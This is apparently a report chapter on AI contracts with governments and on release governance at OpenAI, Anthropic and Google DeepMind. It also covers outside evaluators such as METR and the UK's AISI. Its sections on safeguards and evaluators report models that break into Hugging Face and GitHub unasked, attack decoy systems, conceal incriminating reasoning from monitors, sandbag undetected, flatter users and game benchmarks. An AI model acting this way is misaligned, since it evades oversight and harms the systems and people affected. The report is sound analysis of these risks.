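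Both sides could claim success. Hegseth had said publicly that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to models for every lawful purpose, and the contract contains the permission he wanted. OpenAI says the deal protects three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It also says the department agreed not to use OpenAI's services in intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement.

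The contract wording ties OpenAI's exclusions closely to the law. If department policy stopped requiring human control of some weapon, and no law or regulation required it either, the sentence on autonomous weapons would no longer exclude that use. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published passages only partly support this. They cite the department's directive on autonomous weapons as dated January 2023, which points to a particular version, but they cite the surveillance statutes only by the year Congress passed them and give no date for "Department policy".

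OpenAI's stronger protection is technical. The model runs only in the cloud, and the company keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, including the classifiers. It can therefore see and block some uses, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. The department broke with Anthropic over a veto written in a contract, but accepted OpenAI's control over the software that filters requests. It is unclear from the published passages what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful request. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

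### The proposed clause for federal contracts

On 6 March, a week after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause for civilian purchasing, GSAR 552.239-7001. The draft gave the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and took precedence over the vendor's commercial terms. It also let the government test the system at any time and required notice of changes. Subject to Inquiry (2026), a law firm's blog, noted that the clause would go into all solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities.

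The licence and the precedence rule would have given civilian agencies roughly what Hegseth wanted for the military. A vendor could have kept an exclusion in its usage policy but could not have enforced it against the government. A licence doesn't change how a model behaves, so an agency that wants to use a model for every lawful purpose also needs terms on refusals and safeguards. Otherwise, it may pay for rights it can't use in practice.

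The draft also created a problem for companies that sell other firms' models. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines the contractor as the company that deals directly with GSA, and that company may be an adapting developer. If the original developer's policy excludes a use, the adapting developer has no right to sell the model to the government for that use. It would have to negotiate a wider licence, find another model or promise something it can't deliver.

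After industry objected, GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. The clause's title changed from the safeguarding of AI systems to the safeguarding of data within large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The revised clause is narrower and would not cover a common office program with AI built in, so the vendor's ordinary usage policy would apply unless the agency negotiated something else.

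Contractors within the narrower scope face more work than before, and the law firm PilieroMazza describes their duties as far more detailed and enforceable. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the duties pass down through the whole supply chain, so they also apply to the original developer and to companies with no direct government contract. If the original developer rejects them, its model would be hard for anyone to sell to the government.

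Comments on the June draft closed on 3 August. GSA had said that it might adopt the clause through formal rulemaking or through a deviation, which is a quicker change to its own purchasing rules (Parker Poe, 2026). Will reports that GSA has issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts, which suggests that the agency now has more than proposals to work from. A vendor should therefore check the licence and precedence terms in its own solicitation, since they may differ from those in both drafts.

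### The public client's argument and the developer's

The case for "any lawful use" has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Elected officials, and the laws they pass, should settle what a public body may do.
2. A usage policy that forbids a lawful use hands part of that decision to a company nobody elected.
3. A public body should therefore insist on the right to put a model to any lawful use.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, similarly argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

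Few people would deny the first premise. The second is weaker, because a government refused by one developer can pursue the same use by other means. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If so, Anthropic could veto only the use of its own product. The premise is stronger when alternatives are few or slow to install. OpenAI says several other leading developers generally share its red lines, and a client that needs 180 days to remove a model can't switch suppliers as soon as it discovers a restriction.

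The developer's case has a similar form:

1. The developer has trained and tested the model, so it knows better than the client where the model is unreliable.
2. A supplier may decline to supply a use that it considers dangerous or wrong.
3. The developer may therefore exclude some uses, including lawful ones.

The first premise is often true of the model but less often of the system, because the developer may never have seen the client's data, and a client such as the Pentagon runs its own tests. The second premise doesn't depend on the first. A developer that objects to surveillance on principle needs no evidence that the model is unreliable, but it also can't claim that its technical knowledge settles the matter.

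To test both arguments, suppose an army's medical service wants to use the discharge assistant at a field hospital where no doctor is free to check the drafts, so a medic would send them on unread. Assume the law allows this. The developer has tested the assistant on 60 records of battle injuries and found serious errors in six drafts, or 10%. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 20%.

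Under the public client's argument, an officer who answers to the government and the courts may accept this risk. But the officer can't judge how big the risk is from the fact that a use is lawful, since a lawful use can still go wrong one time in ten. If the developer permits every lawful use and doesn't share its results, the officer accepts a risk without knowing about it.

The developer's argument is a good reason to hand over those results and refuse to vouch for the assistant, but a poor reason for the developer to make the final decision, because the developer doesn't know what happens without the assistant. If the next hospital would otherwise receive no summary, a draft with a one-in-ten chance of a serious error may still help the patient. In this case, it seems best for the developer to disclose the evidence and for the officer to decide and sign. The developer should still be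 able to decline, and its case for doing so is strongest when a mistake can't be undone and would harm people who had no say.

Anthropic excludes autonomous weapons from the permitted uses of its model. The Pentagon can argue that its own directive already requires rigorous testing, so an unreliable model would never be approved. If that is right, the exclusion barely restricts the department, because it forbids only what the department would reject anyway. How much the exclusion matters depends on whether one trusts the department to test properly and keep its policy.

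A more reliable model would weaken Amodei's case against autonomous weapons. Most of the objection to mass surveillance does not depend on model errors, and a more reliable model would make such surveillance easier. A contract should therefore treat an exclusion based on unreliability differently from one based on principle.

### A workable term

The hospital group and its adapting developer could agree on something like this:

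1. An annex names every excluded use and gives the reason for each. The developer may not object to any other lawful use within the intended use.
2. Where the reason is unreliability, the annex states the test result that would lift the exclusion.
3. The hospital may ask in writing for an exception covering a class of cases. A named officer of the developer replies with reasons within ten working days, or within two days in an emergency. Without a reply the exclusion stays in force.
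4. The developer gives 90 days' written notice of any new restriction, including a refusal or safeguard that would block requests the hospital makes routinely. Until then the old terms apply, and the hospital may leave without penalty.
5. The developer may act sooner only if the law requires it or the use is causing serious harm. It must explain its reasons in writing the same day.

The adapting developer can promise this only if the original developer agrees, so it needs matching terms in their contract before it signs with the hospital.

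The third term addresses the problem Michael described by allowing exceptions for a whole class of cases in advance, such as discharge summaries for 16- and 17-year-olds on adult wards, so no doctor has to call the developer about one patient. The fourth responds to a fear raised by the government's lawyer, who told the D.C. Circuit there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios. It covers refusals and safeguards because an update can block a use without a change to the contract. To comply, the developer would have to run a fixed set of the hospital's ordinary requests before each update and report any new refusals.

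Ninety days should be enough for a hospital whose doctors can go back to writing their own summaries. A client that has built the model into many systems needs longer. The 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude is a reasonable starting point.

The closed list is the developer's largest concession. The developer gives up the right to object to uses that nobody foresaw at signing, and the fifth term restores only part of that right. A developer may reasonably charge more for a closed list or agree to it only a year at a time.

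Terms like these help only if both sides accept that there may be some exclusions. The Pentagon wanted no exclusions and Anthropic would not give up its last two, so better drafting would probably not have saved the contract. A client and developer should find out whether they have this disagreement before they sign.

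## The developer's decision to release

Before a client can order anything built on a general-purpose model, the original developer has to release that model. The leading laboratories publish their rules for deciding whether to release a model, and these deal mainly with catastrophes. The *Preparedness Framework*, for example, covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

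The harm from a wrong dose in a discharge summary is far below either threshold, so the hospital group should not take a developer's decision to release a model as evidence that the model is fit for its wards.

### Testing the model against thresholds

OpenAI's account of its release of the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 covers most of the steps. First, OpenAI compares what the model can do with *thresholds*, which describe dangerous abilities. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" threshold if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

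Testers try to measure what a determined attacker could get the model to do, so they use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. The results of the automated tests go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise run by human experts.

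On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that followed. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the test material had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led exercises, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that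 level.

### The safeguards report

A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. For Astra, OpenAI considered two ways: a criminal could use the model for an attack, or the model could attack something without being asked.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, although nobody had asked them to. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A review held only before release would have come too late to prevent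 the breach.

The evidence on criminal use was encouraging but incomplete. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers and account checks to stop the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

To test whether models would attack surrounding systems without being asked, OpenAI placed decoys around very hard tasks. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but a limited number of tests can't show that the behaviour never occurs. A model with no attempts in 300 tests, for example, could still have a true rate of about 1%.

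The evidence on monitoring was worse. OpenAI runs classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra also escaped detection when testers told it to underperform on purpose. One of the safeguards on which the release depended therefore worked less well on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, pointing out that the evasion occurred mostly when testers had asked for it and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break restrictions.

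OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so whether they passed is a matter of judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the current version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". An order that asks only for an "accurate and safe" model also fails to specify how much assurance is required.

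For Critical models, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Its actual response was less strict. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, held back its largest run until 28 August and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, announced that the company would revise the framework, but two weeks later it was still judging Astra by the thresholds of April 2025. OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt began only with the designation on 1 September, when stronger safeguards were in place. On that reading, though, a developer can postpone the duty to halt by taking longer to designate a model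 as Critical.

A client gets these safeguards along with the model. If the monitor flags a task that the client's software has sent to Astra, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes happen to legitimate work, so a discharge assistant built on Astra would need a way to tell the doctor that a draft is missing.

### Challenge, recommendation and decision

After reading both reports, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. It cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it, because the leadership can decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one year at a time. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk.

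The quality of the group's advice depends on the people who prepare the reports. OpenAI disputes the reported closure of its Preparedness team, which did much of this work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision. Its Safety and Security Committee gained a stronger power in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure. The committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", according to Delaware News (2025). That wording gives the committee a veto, although its chair has spoken only of requesting delays. The chair can also attend every board meeting of the for-profit company, Fortune reported.

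Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the directors of the for-profit company may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that followed the restructuring, regards this as the most important of 20 concessions. The rule would be hard to enforce because a director who wants the revenue can usually argue that release serves the mission of benefiting humanity.

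Anthropic organises its decision around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weak points before it goes to the two executives who decide. Anthropic can release a new model between reports, but it publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. At least 200 employees see the full report, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer if they prefer.

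According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. If a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, staff prepare a safety case, and a corporate governance body reviews it before general release. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced this procedure in February 2025 and later extended the reviews to large internal rollouts (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026). A review of that version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section "thin" and finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

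| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, after comments from colleagues | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Who can reverse or stop it | Board; Safety and Security Committee | Board and Trust, by refusing approval, if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks; otherwise only the board's general authority | Not clearly set out |
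| What the company publishes | Test results, reasons for release, safeguards for models above High | Risk Reports with redactions; a system card for each model | Model cards with safety results |

The power to reverse a release is less useful than the power to stop it, because people may already be using the model. A board that hears of the decision afterwards can still order a return to the old version if the developer hosts the model, but it can't recall copies that outsiders have downloaded.

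### The board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

A major client can also take part in the developer's decision. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine. In 2021 the two companies set up the review process for a joint *Deployment Safety Board*. According to *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), they agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one would get a joint review before its first release or a later deployment. They reviewed GPT-4, among other models.

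In the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, Roose (2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

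The other cases concern OpenAI itself. In *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, Hagey (2025) of the Wall Street Journal reports that Altman, the chief executive, told the company's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Altman also reportedly told a colleague that the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint board's review. When the colleague checked, the company's top lawyer could not explain where Altman had got that impression.

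A joint board seems like a strong arrangement because the client knows the product and the developer knows the model. In these cases, the weakness was in how releases reached the board. Microsoft had the model and could run it without asking, and OpenAI's directors relied on what the chief executive told them. Companies that want such a board should make it technically impossible to switch the model on without the board's recorded approval, and should send both companies' directors a copy of each approval.

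Developers should also settle who decides whether a release needs review, which was the disputed point with GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's current framework gives that decision to the Safety Advisory Group when there is doubt.

It is unclear whether the joint board still operates. OpenAI's two current frameworks describe how releases are approved but give the board no role, and Microsoft's framework leaves the decision to its own executives.

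### The overly flattering GPT-4o

Ten days after OpenAI adopted its current framework, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI gave its account of the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

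OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's behaviour had looked good. In an *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the people who had the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experts talk with the model, and some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI had no test to measure.

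OpenAI released the update on the strength of favourable test results, despite the experts' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The update reached all users on 25 April 2025. By the end of that weekend OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday 28 April.

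The A/B test should have counted for very little here. People tend to like flattery, so good ratings were likely whether the update was better or just more flattering. The training had the same flaw, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A hospital could make the same mistake if it judged its assistant by how much the ward doctors liked it, since doctors may well prefer a draft that repeats their own wrong diagnosis.

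OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour at each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if they were hard to measure and the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also planned to run a trial phase with volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing and add new tests for sycophancy. These sensible changes make testers' impressions a possible reason to stop a release rather than one opinion among many, although OpenAI did not give any particular tester a veto.

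The model's flattery would not have crossed the thresholds for severe harm, which are meant for outcomes such as thousands of deaths. Clients who build on a model are much more likely to encounter this kind of fault than a catastrophe.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contains four safety commitments. The accord had no deadlines at first, but in early December the companies agreed on the ones below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

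| Layer | What each company is to do | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Only if the company makes the standards a condition of release |
| Internal safety team | Form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 | Not through the accord |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Not through the accord |
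| Independent board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Only if the company's own rules give it that power |

The accord alone gives none of the four layers the power to stop a release. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a model the next day. The auditors' independence is a separate problem.

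The accord may still matter inside a company. A safety team with a formal task can put an objection in writing, and a board committee that meets to review compliance will want to know how the company responded. OpenAI's committee already has the power to act on such an objection, but at a company where the committee can only review, executives can release the model despite it.

Microsoft is not among the six, so the accord doesn't replace the joint board as a check on what a major client does with a developer's model.

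### Delay under competition

Any rule that lets someone stop a release is harder to use when a competitor is about to release something similar. Anthropic rewrote its policy for this reason. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

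The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. The first is when Anthropic clearly has the lead, and the second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. In other situations the company may pause but has not promised to. This is a weakness because neither commitment applies in a close race with careless rivals, where the danger is probably greatest.

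OpenAI has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

Developers sometimes delay a model or restrict its release. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. An adapting developer that had planned to build on the next Claude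 model now can't give its clients a date.

The training delay may benefit the world only slightly. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Their estimate is modeled rather than measured, but it is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. A short delay can still be worthwhile for Anthropic's clients if the safeguards are better by the end.

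A week before Amodei's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

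It is hard to know how common these doubts are, since "many" could mean dozens or hundreds. They still matter because these employees work closest to the models and have little formal say in decisions. Staff at both companies can raise concerns, and a large number at Anthropic can read the full Risk Report, but neither framework lets them stop a release.

According to public accounts, management made the decision to wait in both the Astra case and Anthropic's November delays. These cases are evidence that executives will accept some delay for safety when they are persuaded. They aren't evidence of what happens when a veto would matter, which is when a committee or a group of staff wants to stop and the chief executive does not.

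### Should executives have the final word?

Executives are better placed to weigh the dangers of a release against its benefits than a committee that deals only with safety. A model like Astra can also help the people who defend computer systems find flaws, and they lose that help if the developer withholds it. A safety committee gets the blame if a release goes wrong but is unlikely to get any if a useful model arrives late, so it may say no too often. Executives can also act within hours when a released model misbehaves. When they make the decision, everyone knows whom to hold responsible, whereas if five bodies must each agree, each can assume that the others have checked.

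The first objection to letting executives decide is that their company earns revenue from a release, while much of the harm from a bad one would fall on strangers. A chief executive who sincerely wants to be careful can still give favourable evidence too much weight, as OpenAI did with the ratings for GPT-4o. OpenAI's management also appoints the advisers, decides what counts as sufficient and can begin rewriting the rules while a decision is pending. Even if it does all this in good faith, outsiders have little reason to trust the result.

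An executive can argue that a delay would achieve nothing because a rival will release a similar model next month anyway. This is sometimes true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody delays even when all of them would prefer to. Anthropic requires its board and Trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument. That seems right, because executives under pressure are most likely to talk themselves into a release this way.

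The arguments for executives mostly support letting them decide when to go ahead, and are much weaker as reasons to deny anyone else the power to stop a release. A board committee that can only block a release does not have to run the company or weigh every benefit, and management can come back with better safeguards. To limit the real danger of excessive caution, the committee could be required to give written reasons and to reconsider by a fixed date.

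Such a veto would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because no one would have taken a change in a chatbot's manner to the board. The expert testers noticed the change. For faults of this kind, it would have helped more to let the lead tester hold the update for a week while OpenAI built a test for what the testers had sensed.

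## What outside evaluators contribute, and whether they can block

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though its own testers had doubts about it. Outside evaluators rarely have more power to stop a release than those testers did. Their findings can still matter, because executives, regulators and clients have reason to trust a judgement from someone who isn't selling the model. How much they should trust it depends on what the evaluator could examine and whether the evaluator was free to publish the result.

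### What an evaluator needs from the developer

An evaluator should test the version that the developer will release. Developers often hand over an earlier version because they are still adjusting the model. The results then apply to the released version only if the model changed little after testing, and the evaluator usually has to take the developer's word for that. The evaluator could check with little effort by repeating a small sample of the tests on the final version.

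Evaluators also need *enough time*. In June 2026, METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced models, published a quick evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. To find the limits of the model's abilities, METR would have had to build harder tasks. Instead, it relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Short testing periods therefore tend to show what a model can do without establishing what it can't. The US has also asked to test new models before the UK does, which could leave British testers with less time.

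Evaluators need *access with safeguards on and off*. Tests with safeguards off show what a criminal could do after getting past them, and tests with safeguards on show how hard it is to get past them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined both for an earlier OpenAI model, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An evaluator with only the protected version can't tell whether the model is harmless or just well guarded. Testing without safeguards is also risky. AISI disclosed that in one such test, with internet access deliberately left on, a model accessed GitHub, a real outside platform.

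Even together, both kinds of test can fail to reveal that a safeguard doesn't run everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. An evaluator who tested the ordinary product in those months would have found the filters working, and would have needed the company's records of where they ran to discover the gap.

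*Knowledge of training* matters because a model can learn to do well on a test without learning what the test is meant to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks. An evaluator who knows what the developer rewarded in training can at least judge how likely that is. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning, which is much better evidence than a list of scores.

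Finally, evaluators need *freedom to publish*. Suppose an evaluator examines ten models and finds serious faults in four. If the developers block those four reports, the public sees only the six favourable ones and may conclude that the evaluator never finds serious faults. Readers also can't tell whether a missing report means a bad result or no test.

### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

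In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to *misalignment* from "very low" to "low". A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models as they stood on 15 July, supports the new rating with eight claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and is unknown to Anthropic.

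Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

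This reason will get weaker as models improve. If Anthropic trained a more capable model and kept the same safeguards, METR's agreement about the July models would be weak evidence that the new model's risk was low. A client told only that "METR agrees the risk is low" would not know this.

METR's reviewers were much less satisfied with the evidence than with the conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

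METR had no power over any release. Its review came out on 20 October, two months after Anthropic published the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept every conclusion. That is reassuring about this review, but if Anthropic had blocked it, the public might never have known it existed.

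The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a six-member METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of its risk analysis.

Better access doesn't always give the public better evidence. METR saw far more confidential material for two November publications on the danger that AI could speed up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence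 that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what such gaps can hide. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Both descriptions are defensible summaries of 1.97, but they leave a reader with quite different impressions.

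METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. This right is a good minimum for any evaluator who works with confidential material. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but they know how much of the conclusion they are taking on trust.

### AISI's December tests of two Astra models

AISI's tests had a narrower aim, which was to find out whether a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building a simulated network called Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, this one had no weak path planted for the model to find (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

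The results below come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The headline's five hours refer to a single run, which cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, though even that would be alarming. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

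AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network during the attack. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. The tests therefore show that the models can defeat strong static defences, but not how they would do against a security team that notices an intruder and responds.

OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber abilities, and AISI said its results supported that rating. Success on a single simulated network is weak evidence for one half of OpenAI's definition, that a model can find unknown flaws in many real systems. It is much better evidence for the other half, that a model can attack a hardened target in a new way.

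The tests could not show whether OpenAI should release either model, because that depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, and AISI had switched them off. If OpenAI had rated the models only "High", the results would have been a strong reason to demand tighter protection.

AISI also had no power to stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, three months before AISI published. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, but Constantin reports that the tests lasted only four days, ending on 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model a few days later. At most, AISI could have given private advice beforehand.

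### Five powers an evaluator could have

| Power | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The developer can fix a fault before anyone exploits it | The developer can ignore it without anyone finding out |
| Published findings | Clients and regulators can act on them | They often arrive after release |
| Right to a written answer | The executives' reasons go on record | The executives can give poor reasons and go ahead |
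| Right to delay | The developer has time for a fix or another test | The delay may end before the fix is ready |
| Veto | The release stops, however keen the developer is | A mistaken evaluator can block a good model |

Publishing a review can have effects. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR (2026) published an updated review in May that anticipated them. The criticism improved the public argument but did not stop a release.

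When a developer releases a model in stages, an evaluator who publishes findings during the limited release can still influence the decision to give everyone access. OpenAI, for example, at first gave GPT-6 Astra only to selected organisations, according to OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026).

A right to a written answer places little burden on the developer. If METR had been entitled to one in October, Anthropic would have had to explain why it considered its monitoring adequate despite the withheld examples. A client could then have compared METR's and Anthropic's positions.

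### Should an evaluator have a veto?

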